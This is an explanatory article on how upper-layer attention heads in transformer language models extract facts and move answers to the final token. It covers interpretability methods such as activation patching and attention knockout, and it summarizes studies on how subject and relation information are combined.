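# How upper-layer attention heads extract facts and move answers to the final token

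## How attention carries information to the final token

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. After the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", a competent model ranks "Italy" first. That word isn't in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve a fact it learned in training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of many stacked layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one word of the prompt to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each word separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, have spent several years tracing how information about a fact moves from the word "Colosseum" to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Attention heads in the upper layers carry out much of the last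 stage of this process.

Researchers split such a fact into three parts. The Colosseum is the subject, "is in the country of" expresses the relation, and Italy is the attribute.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). The examples below treat the word as one token to keep the arithmetic short. The final token is the last token of the prompt, here "of". The model computes a prediction at every position, but only the one at the final token determines how the text continues.

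Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model keeps one such vector per position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel: components read from it and write to it, and it does no processing itself. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

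$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final token with a set of unembedding vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product with the vector for "Italy" is the score, or logit, of "Italy". A function called softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities. Because the last vector is a sum, each score is a sum too, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original token vector. Much of what researchers can measure about a single head depends on this.

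The MLP takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. One common reading treats the MLP as a memory in which each row of the second matrix is a stored vector, added to the stream when the input matches a learned pattern. An MLP can therefore add "Italian" or "Rome" to the vector at "Colosseum", but it can't use "Colosseum" to add them at "of" unless attention has brought information about that word there. Attention is the only component that communicates between positions, so any critical information has to pass through it, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues argue in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Without attention, the model would have only "of" itself at the final token, and could predict only whatever tends to follow "of".

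Attention in these models lets a position read only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Colosseum" is therefore the same at every layer whether the prompt continues with "is in the country of" or "is in the city of". The early and middle layers add information there without access to the relation, so the model has to select the country over the city at a later position, either at the relation's tokens or at the final token. In outline, Geva and colleagues propose that early MLPs add many attributes to the subject's vector, and upper attention heads then pick out the requested one.

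Information can also reach the final token in more than one step. A head in layer 10 can copy something from "Colosseum" to "country", and a head in layer 20 can then copy it from "country" to "of". Several of the methods below handle such multi-step routes badly.

### What one attention head does

An attention head has two separable functions. The QK (query-key) circuit sets how much weight the current position gives to each earlier position, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what a position contributes once it receives that weight.

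For the QK circuit, the head compares the vector at the final position $n$ with the vector at each position $j$ through a learned matrix $W_{QK}$, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{n,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_n W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the head's internal dimension, often 64 or 128. This is small compared with the dimension of the residual stream, so a head reads and writes only a small part of what the stream contains. In the OV circuit, the head multiplies each source vector by a second learned matrix, $W_{OV}$, scales the result by the attention weight, and sums the scaled vectors at position $n$.

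Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they studied, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so once the weight on a source is fixed, the effect of that source depends only on the source itself.

Putting the pieces together gives the formula that much of the later evidence uses. The contribution of one head, reading from source position $j$, to the score of word $t$ is

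$$c_{j \to t} = a_{n,j}\,\left(x_j W_{OV}\right)\cdot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of $t$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out this version along with the rest of the notation. It holds up to normalization. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each component and again before the final scores, and the scale depends on everything else in the stream. For one fixed prompt, the rescaling is close to a constant factor, so comparisons between words and between sources survive. Comparisons of raw values across prompts are less safe.

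For example, an upper-layer head at "of" might give 0.6 of its attention to "Colosseum", 0.3 to "country" and 0.1 to the remaining tokens. The numbers here and in the table are invented. Each cell shows the dot product of the transformed source vector with the word's unembedding vector, followed by that product times the attention weight.

| Source | Weight | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
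| Colosseum | 0.6 | 5 → 3.0 | 4 → 2.4 | 0 → 0.0 |
| country | 0.3 | 2 → 0.6 | −1 → −0.3 | 2 → 0.6 |
| other tokens | 0.1 | 0 → 0.0 | 0 → 0.0 | 0 → 0.0 |
| Head total | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The head raises the logit of "Italy" by 3.6 and that of "Rome" by 2.1, and the difference of 1.5 multiplies the odds of "Italy" against "Rome" by about 4.5. Most of the increase for "Italy" comes from the subject, but the subject raises "Rome" almost as much. The small contribution from "country" widens the gap. We couldn't learn this from the attention weights alone, because a head could put 0.6 of its attention on "Colosseum" and still contribute nothing if its OV circuit mapped that vector to zero.

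Recent models change some of these parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists grouped-query attention and gated MLPs in Llama 3, and a compressed form of attention and mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3. In grouped-query attention, several heads share their key and value matrices without changing the formula. However, most experiments on factual recall used older, smaller models with the classical design, such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia.

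### Recalling an attribute and copying a word

A factual recall prompt states a subject and a relation and stops where the attribute should come, so the model has to supply the attribute from its weights. Researchers also require the model to get the answer right. Geva and colleagues took their queries from CounterFact, an existing dataset of factual statements, and randomly sampled 1,209 that GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly. They counted the first token of the answer as the attribute, so "Wash" stands in for "Washington". In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) wrote their own prompts, put "Fact:" in front of each, and accepted any prompt for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, though it most often came first. Because of these filters, the results describe successful recall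 and provide little evidence about what happens inside a model that gets a fact wrong.

Copying a word from the prompt is a different task from recalling a fact. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", which already appears in the sentence. The model needs no stored knowledge about Mary, but it must select the right one of the two names and reproduce it at the final token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences of this kind in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and introduced the term "name-mover heads".

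A head's OV circuit can show whether the head copies tokens or extracts attributes. In a copying head, attention to a word raises that word's own score, so attending to "Mary" makes "Mary" a more likely output. A head that extracts attributes raises the score of a different word, such as "Italy" when it attends to "Colosseum". Elhage and colleagues tested for copying using the eigenvalues of the full path from input token through the OV circuit to output score. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own scores. By that test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Elhage and colleagues call this strong evidence rather than proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens it reads. Wang and colleagues used a more direct measure, the copy score. They took the vector at a name's position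 after the first MLP, passed it through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and counted how often that name ranked among the top five tokens.

The boundary is less sharp than the two examples suggest. Elhage and colleagues mention heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the words themselves. And when a head writes "Italy" while attending to "Colosseum", its own weights may map the building to the country, or earlier layers may already have put "Italy" into the vector at "Colosseum", in which case the head only passes it along. The output looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the weights more closely.

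### How researchers measure a head's role

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there. It shows which tokens that state is closest to, but it can miss information held in a form the unembedding does not pick up. Lincroft and colleagues give an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower". Readings from early layers are less reliable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that rare tokens dominate them, probably because the unembedding cannot decode states so far from the output. More generally, Barez and colleagues stress that decoding something from a state does not establish that later layers use it.

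Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to one component at a time. It multiplies the output of a head or an MLP by a word's unembedding vector to measure how much that output directly raises or lowers the word's score. In the invented example, the head's direct logit attribution for "Italy" is 3.6, of which 3.0 comes from "Colosseum" and 0.6 from "country". The method misses any effect a head has through later components, and it counts output that later components cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of such cancellation in a four-layer model, where six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 90% of what one first-layer head had written. They then built four prompts on which that first-layer head appeared to favor the right answer, and replaced the head's input with unrelated text.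 Its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it could not have come from the prompt. This result covers only one head in one small model, but it is reason enough to check direct logit attribution against an intervention.

Chughtai and colleagues, who used the split by source to separate subject from relation, warn that it may mislead on longer prompts because models store information on intermediate tokens. In the example, part of the 0.6 from "country" could be information about the Colosseum that an earlier head moved there.

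In an intervention, experimenters change part of a model's computation and measure the effect on its output. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, save a component's output, and insert it into a run on a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If a patch from the Louvre run moves the answer from "Rome" toward "Paris", the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching can miss any component that treats both prompts alike, so this pair would not reveal a head that promotes city names in general. To find the components that respond to the relation, experimenters would keep the Colosseum in both prompts and ask for its city in one and its country in the other.

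The direction of the patch also affects what an experiment can show. Noising, which inserts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, tests whether a component is necessary for the behavior. Denoising, which inserts clean activations into a corrupted run, tests whether restoring the component is sufficient to bring the behavior back. If the answer requires two heads together, corrupting either one does damage, but restoring only one has no effect. If either head is enough by itself, corrupting one has no visible effect, but restoring either one repairs the answer. Running only one direction can therefore miss half the mechanism. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method can also change the conclusions.

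Ordinary patching lets the change spread through all later layers, so it measures a head's total effect. Path patching confines the change to chosen routes. Wang and colleagues, who introduced it under that name, let a head's patched output reach its target through the residual stream and MLPs but not through other attention heads. This shows whether one component affects another directly, but it can miss influence along untested paths. When head A appears to drive the answer, it may write the answer itself or only influence where head B attends, and ordinary patching doesn't distinguish between these cases.

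Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This shows what breaks without the component, but general disruption can look like evidence of a specific role, because later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score other models' answers, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning it puts the network into states it doesn't normally enter. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a reference set of prompts, so it measures only the effect of information that varies across that set. With prompts of the form "[landmark] is in the country of", mean ablation of the invented head would remove most of the information it carries about the Colosseum but keep its general push toward countries. Wang and colleagues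 found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. Both kinds can understate a head's importance, because other heads sometimes take over when it is removed.

Geva and colleagues devised attention knockout for factual recall. It cuts the connection between two positions while leaving the attention heads in place. For every head in a layer, they set the comparison score between the positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They blocked a window of layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because neighboring layers could carry the same information. If the probability of the right answer falls, critical information travels directly between those positions in those layers. Geva and colleagues contrast this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that shows where information sits by restoring saved states in a run on perturbed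 input. Knockout misses information that has already moved to a third position and arrives from there.

Blocking attention to one token also raises the weights on the others, because the softmax makes the remaining weights add up to 1. If the invented head can't attend to "Colosseum", its weight on "country" rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and the other tokens get 0.25. The head then adds 1.5 each to "Italy" and "Spain". This removes the lead of 3.0 that "Italy" had over "Spain", but more than doubles the push toward countries in general.

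## How the requested attribute is read from the subject

The usual account of this process comes from Geva and colleagues' 2023 experiments on GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). In one example, the model completes the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The early layers add facts about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name, producing an enriched subject representation. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the final token, "by". In the last step, called attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to read "Apple" from the subject's vector and write it at the final token.

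Separate experiments support each step. The order of arrival has held up best, including in later work on other models. The account of what the heads read has changed more, mainly because of 2026 experiments on how early the subject's vector is ready.

### The relation arrives before the subject

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when information about the subject and the relation reaches the final token. They blocked the final token's attention to the subject's positions within a window of layers, which they moved up through the network. They then did the same for the other positions, which they took to express the relation. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions cut it by 35 to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Subject information arrived in the same range of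 layers whether the prompt began with the subject or the relation, so word order doesn't explain the result.

Most of the subject information comes from one position. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. The answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100% if the last subject token was among those blocked, and usually changed little if that token was left unblocked. This makes sense, because the last token of a name is the only one in it that can attend to the whole name. The relation seems to arrive more gradually, since blocking its positions in a single layer at a time made no significant difference.

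The 60% figure is probably too high as a measure of subject information. In both models, blocking the first token of the prompt hurts predictions whatever that token is, and many of the queries begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40%. For the relation, a steady loss of about 20% across layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J fell to less than 5%. Both peaks still appeared in the same order.

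Part of the first-token effect may come from the blocked attention weight shifting to other positions. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, avoided this by setting the weight to zero after the softmax, so the other weights kept their values. They studied a different task, in which Qwen3-8B copies a name from the prompt, but the layers that read the name were also in the second half of the network.

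*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) provides better support for the order, using activation patching on four newer models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. At every second layer, Agarwal replaced the whole vector at the final token with the vector from another prompt. If a prompt about the capital of France receives the vector from a prompt about the language of France, and the answer switches from "Paris" to "French", the vector at that layer already controls which relation the model applies. If the vector comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the answer switches to "Tokyo", it already controls the answer for a particular subject.

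In Llama-3-8B, the relation switch first worked in more than 40% of cases at layer 10, and the subject switch at layer 20. Across the four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers. The size of the gap depends on the threshold (at 50%, it shrinks to four layers in Llama-3.2-3B), but the relation came first at every threshold Agarwal tried. A control experiment shows that the early signal is largely independent of the subject. Agarwal inserted, for example, the vector for the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. At the best middle layer for each model, 79 to 86% of such patches produced the equivalent of "French", and at most 11% produced the equivalent of "Japanese". The final token had therefore received something like a request for a language, with little information about which country's. Only part of this evidence is about facts, because five of the eight types of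 prompt concern grammar or vocabulary, such as past tenses and opposites.

Agarwal also swapped vectors at the subject's own position, which changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers. Success in the early layers is expected, because swapping the subject's vector at the bottom of the network is nearly the same as changing the word. In the late layers, the swap worked only 2 to 4% of the time, because the information needed from the subject had already moved to the final token. In Llama-3-8B, this change came at around layers 20 to 22.

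### What the early layers put into the subject's vector

Geva and colleagues needed a way to measure how much a vector contains about its subject. For each subject they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words and word fragments, which left a set $A_s$ of roughly 1,100 related tokens. They then applied the logit lens to the vector, took its 50 highest-scoring tokens $T_{50}$, and computed

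$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject, and the final token. When Geva and colleagues averaged the word vectors that enter the first layer across all the subject's tokens, the rate was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

The lists of tokens illustrate enrichment. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 include "Jr", "Sr" and "era", which could follow almost any man's name. By layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the layer-40 list has "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So the vector holds loose associations along with facts, and the attributes rate doesn't distinguish between them because it counts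 any token that occurs near the subject in Wikipedia.

To find the source of this information, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs to zero at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing the early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs in the same way lowered it by less than 30%. Early MLPs therefore do most of the enrichment in GPT-2, and the results for GPT-J were similar. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found a larger role for early attention layers in models based on Qwen.

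The number of layers removed at once matters. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Phi-2 that removed one attention or MLP block at a time. After the first layer, no single removal had much effect on the final vector for the subject, and no layer stood out as the place where the model completes it. The two results suggest that neighboring layers build this vector together, so the model can lose one of them but not ten.

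Models that accept images also test how much depends on these early layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports two important sites in every text-only language model tested: early layers at the subject's tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. In LLaVA-style models, which attach an image encoder to a language model, only the late site was active when a picture supplied the subject. The language model still had the early MLPs that recall facts from a written name, but the picture did not activate them. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, used both sites for pictures as well as text. Having a fact in the weights is therefore not enough for the early site to contribute, because the right kind of input also has to activate it.

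### Extraction at the final token

By the time the final token reads from the subject, then, the subject's vector contains many related words and the final token has information about the relation. Geva and colleagues proposed that the attention layers pick out the attribute at this point. To test this, they took the combined output of all the heads in layer $\ell$ at the final token, $a_N^{\ell}$, and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix $E$. If $t^*$ is the token that the full model goes on to predict, an extraction event occurs in layer $\ell$ when

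$$\arg\max\left(E\,a_N^{\ell}\right) = t^*$$

This means the attention output of that layer alone must rank "Apple" above the roughly 50,000 other tokens in the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2, attention produced an extraction event in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries, and MLPs did so for 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. The attention events clustered in the same upper layers where knockout had shown subject information reaching the final token. Some MLP events came after an attention layer had already written the attribute, but on other queries only an MLP produced an event, so attention is the main route but not the only one.

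This criterion can miss cases where several layers produce the answer together. If three layers each raise "Apple" to second place, they may jointly put it first without a single extraction event, so the remaining 32% of GPT-2 queries aren't evidence that attention did nothing. The criterion can also overcount because it ignores the size of the output. A layer that ranks "Apple" first while adding almost nothing to its score counts as much as a layer that determines the answer.

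Geva and colleagues next combined the count with knockout. The table shows the percentage of queries with an attention extraction event when the final token can't attend to certain positions.

| Positions the final token cannot attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| all subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| last subject token only | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| all non-subject tokens, including itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
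| itself only | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| everything except the first token | 0 | 0 |

The extraction rate falls by more than half in both models when the final token can't attend to the subject. It also falls a lot when the final token can't attend to itself. In that case, the final token's vector still determines where the heads attend, but the heads can't read information from it.

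In GPT-2, leaving only the last subject token and the final token open gives 44.4%, which is higher than blocking either the subject or all non-subject tokens. Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is centered on these two positions. GPT-J fits this conclusion less well, because the same condition gives 34.8%, compared with 45.6% when all non-subject tokens are blocked. The first token may again be the reason. The two-position condition usually blocks it, whereas blocking the non-subject tokens leaves it open in every prompt that starts with the subject. The last row shows that the first token can't supply the answer by itself, even though blocking it hurts performance.

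Geva and colleagues checked how highly the attribute ranked in the subject's vector at every extraction event that involved a subject representation. Its average rank was 999.5, whereas in the attention output it ranks first by definition. The heads therefore can't always be copying the top-ranked token, as they could if "Apple" already ranked first in the vector at "Music". A rank near 1,000 is within the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the attribute is prominent, but many other tokens rank higher. A few very low rankings may be skewing the average. A low rank can also mean that the vector stores the attribute in a form that the logit lens doesn't decode well. In that case the heads would be translating the information as well as selecting it. Consistent with this, Geva and colleagues found subject-attribute pairs in the weights of some heads.

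Extraction also depends on enrichment. Geva and colleagues replaced the subject vectors read by GPT-2's upper attention layers with vectors from an earlier layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20), which lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Replacing the vectors at other positions lowered the rate less, because those vectors are ready almost immediately. The extraction rate was 0.05 with raw word vectors at the non-subject positions, but 0.59 with the output of the first layer.

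### What the layer-level experiments leave open

All these figures describe whole attention layers. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each layer, and an extraction event depends on their sum. If one head adds 3 to "Rome" and 2 to "Italy", and another adds 3 to "Spain" and 2 to "Italy", the layer ranks "Italy" first with a score of 4, although neither head does. Knockout is coarser still, since a nine-layer window affects 225 heads at once. The 68.2% could therefore come from one specialized head per layer, many heads that each contribute a little, or heads that partly cancel each other.

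The attributes rate and the extraction events both rely on the logit lens, which is a poorer approximation in early layers. This alone could produce a rate that rises with depth. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The experiments also test only the first token of an answer, so they don't show how the model produces the remaining tokens of longer answers.

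Leakage is a more serious problem for the account itself, because knockout misses information that has already moved from "Music" to "owned". Geva and colleagues point out that if cutting a connection damages the prediction, that connection is critical whether or not leakage occurs. But when leakage does occur, knockout can underestimate how much information passes through intermediate positions.

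In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) analyzed 889 queries such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama 2 7B, tracing which components raised the answer's score and which earlier components activated them. They found that enrichment and extraction took place at the relation's tokens and the final token as well as at the subject. The vector at "Mozart's" has no access to the word "mother", so it can't favor "Maria" over "Leopold", his father. The difference between the two names' scores began to grow only at the relation and final positions, after attention had extracted features from the subject. Deeper MLPs and attention layers at those positions then completed the selection. This suggests that the information extracted from the subject can include several candidate answers, and that the model may still be selecting among them afterward.

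The order is even less clear when a question chains several facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with two to four linked facts in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Their interventions were consistent with early MLPs recalling information broadly and deeper attention layers selecting from it. They also inserted intermediate vectors into a separate prompt and examined the text the model generated. On four-fact questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the question's last token by about layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject only at about layer 6. Readings from such early layers are noisy, and the reversal did not appear in two-fact questions, but the final token may sometimes encode an approximate answer long before the upper heads extract anything.

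### How early the subject's vector is ready

The 2023 experiments show that upper layers read an enriched vector, but not how much enrichment a particular fact needs. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg measured this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), using LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They tested each model on 2,000 CounterFact prompts with a one-token answer that the model got right. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a chosen layer, fed them unchanged to every later layer, and checked whether the model still answered "German". The earliest layer whose vectors were enough averaged 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, though a few facts needed layer 15 or 20.

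A head that reads the subject at layer 20 can therefore often extract the attribute from a vector that stopped changing around layer 5. In Agarwal's patching experiments on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the LLaMA model here, the subject starts to determine the answer at the final token at about layer 20. If the two models behave alike, the subject's vector is ready about 15 layers before it determines the answer, and the relation reaches the final token during those layers.

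This seems to conflict with the earlier results from GPT-2, where the attributes rate kept rising into the upper layers and outdated subject vectors reduced extraction. However, the models and measures differ. The attributes rate counts the related words that can be read from a vector with the logit lens, while Hochman and colleagues tested whether the rest of the model could recover one particular fact from it. "German" may be recoverable after layer 5 even if the next 15 layers keep adding other information about Merkel.

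Hochman and colleagues then tested which early layers the model needs to produce a fact. They ran a second prompt about a different subject, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and saved the vectors at his name. In the Merkel prompt, they passed her vector only through a chosen set of layers and gave the layers in between the Gates vectors instead. If the model still answered "German", it could do without those in-between layers. The search started from the input vectors and tried to jump as far up as possible. A jump straight to layer 5 failed because the model answered "English", but a jump to layer 4 worked, and from there the search could jump to layer 8. They call the result a minimal path because the model needs every layer in it, though shorter paths may exist.

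| Average over prompts | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer after which the subject's vector suffices | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Steps in the minimal path, counting the input vectors as one | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Minimal paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

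Retrieving a typical fact takes about five layers of processing in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous, which describes Qwen better than LLaMA. Two thirds of the LLaMA paths skip no layers, and the average skip is 0.7 layers, compared with 2.0 in Qwen.

Hochman and colleagues ran two further tests of what later positions read from the subject. In the first, they let the path finish and then gave all higher layers the vector of the wrong subject. The model lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases, so reading from the subject in those layers is essential, although the test is harsh because the substitute vector actively promotes a wrong answer. The second test did the reverse, giving the higher layers the finished vector of the correct subject and all the lower layers the wrong subject. The model failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases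 in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen, so the finished vector alone could not produce the answer for about half of the facts.

Interference from the wrong subject could explain some of those failures, but another experiment removed that interference. Hochman and colleagues put the finished vector for the right subject into every layer, including the lowest ones. LLaMA still failed on 37% of prompts and Qwen on 62.65%. Since the same vector works when only the later layers receive it, the early layers seem to need the ordinary, unfinished versions. One reason is that information starts leaving the subject before the vector is complete. In 50.1% of the LLaMA paths and 63.8% of the Qwen paths, at least one layer had to pass information about the subject to later positions. About 15% of paths required this at the first layer, where the model can hardly have computed the attribute yet. The final answer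 often depends on several readings of the subject at different stages, some of them through other tokens, which doesn't fit a strict sequence where the model first enriches the subject and then reads it once near the top.

The alternative paths in the table come from a second search that let processing of the subject continue past the layer where it is normally sufficient. For about four in five prompts, this search found a different set of layers that also produced the right answer. These paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network. For about a third of prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the beginning of the ordinary path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. They suggest that this redundancy helps explain why the best layers for editing a fact in a model are often not the ones where localization methods place it.

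The search followed one greedy route at a time, so there are probably more workable paths than it found. The depth of the alternative paths is less certain than their existence. Hochman and colleagues also tried filling the skipped layers with the right subject's most recent vector instead of the wrong subject's. The ordinary paths hardly changed, but the alternative ones ended later, at about layer 18 instead of 14 in LLaMA and 21 instead of 18 in Qwen. It is also unclear whether a model normally uses these deeper layers to enrich the subject, or whether their ability to do so is a leftover from training that works only when an experiment forces information through them.

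## How subject and relation information are combined

To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model has to produce "Italy", although the vector at "Colosseum" also promotes "Rome" and many other related words. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how the model combines the subject and relation to produce the requested attribute.

According to Geva and colleagues, the final token already holds the relation, and upper heads use it as a query to pick the matching attribute out of the subject's vector. Chughtai and colleagues found instead that the outputs of different heads add up. Some heads write several facts about the Colosseum, others write the names of many countries, and "Italy" ranks highest because both groups raise its score. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that heads copy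 the subject itself to the final token, and a later MLP turns it into the answer.

In the formula for a head's contribution, the final token affects only the attention weight $a_{n,j}$. When a head attends to "Colosseum", its output depends on the vector there, which is the same whatever relation follows. The same head therefore can't extract "Italy" when the relation is country and "Rome" when it is city. The relation can only change which heads attend to the subject, and how strongly.

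| | Selection | Addition | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What heads write when they read "Colosseum" | mainly the requested attribute | the same facts, whatever the relation | the subject itself |
| What the relation does | sets which heads attend to the subject | raises every word of the right kind | tells the MLP what to look up |
| What MLPs at the final token do | little | raise every word of the right kind | turn the subject into the attribute |

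### Attribution by source token

Chughtai and colleagues' evidence comes from 106 prompts covering ten relations, mostly in Pythia-2.8b. For each head, Chughtai and colleagues took the direct logit attribution for the right attribute $a$ and split it by the position the head read from:

$$D_S = \sum_{j \in \text{subject}} c_{j \to a} \qquad D_R = \sum_{j \in \text{relation}} c_{j \to a}$$

They averaged each quantity over all prompts with the same relation. For that relation, a head is a subject head if $D_S$ is more than ten times $D_R$, a relation head if $D_R$ is more than ten times $D_S$, and a mixed head otherwise. The invented head in the first section, with 3.0 from "Colosseum" and 0.6 from "country", has a ratio of 5, so it would count as mixed.

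Among the ten heads with the largest attribution on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed. These shares vary by relation. For "is in the country of", the top ten included four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads, while for "plays the sport of", seven were mixed. Chughtai and colleagues call the classification threshold somewhat arbitrary and the edge of the mixed group fuzzy, so the existence of heads at both extremes matters more than the exact percentages.

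L23H22 (head 22 in layer 23, counting both from 0) is a mixed head for countries. On the Colosseum prompt, it raised "Italy" by 0.96 from the subject's tokens and by 0.30 from the relation's. The word it raised most from the relation's tokens was "France" for the Eiffel Tower and "India" for the Taj Mahal. The relation has the same wording in all three prompts, so earlier layers must have moved information about the landmark onto the relation's tokens.

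### Heads that write the wrong kind of fact

A head can extract a fact about the subject even when the relation asks for something else. Chughtai and colleagues found that on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still substantially promoted "basketball", which they call a misfire. One such head, L22H17, attended strongly to Jordan whatever the prompt asked about him. Basketball was the only sport it promoted, and it attended less to athletes from other sports, so its behavior depended far more on the subject than on the relation.

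L17H2, which writes facts about countries, was an exception because it attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city. This matches the selection Geva and colleagues described, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all involving countries. They compared attention across relations for several heads but only one subject, Jordan, so their results give at best a rough idea of how rare selection is.

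Relation heads, by contrast, promote much the same words for every subject. On "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the most important relation head promoted "territory" and "countries" most, and "France" came eleventh, behind "England" and "Netherlands". On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the top relation head promoted soccer and tennis but also ballet and violin, so its category seems to be things a person can play. Chughtai and colleagues also took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject and inserted them into a prompt about another. Average performance on sports did not fall. For countries, the right answer's lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly.

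The MLPs at the final token behave like relation heads but boost a wider range of answers. Summed over all layers, they boosted many sports or many countries without favoring the right one, and by similar amounts regardless of the subject.

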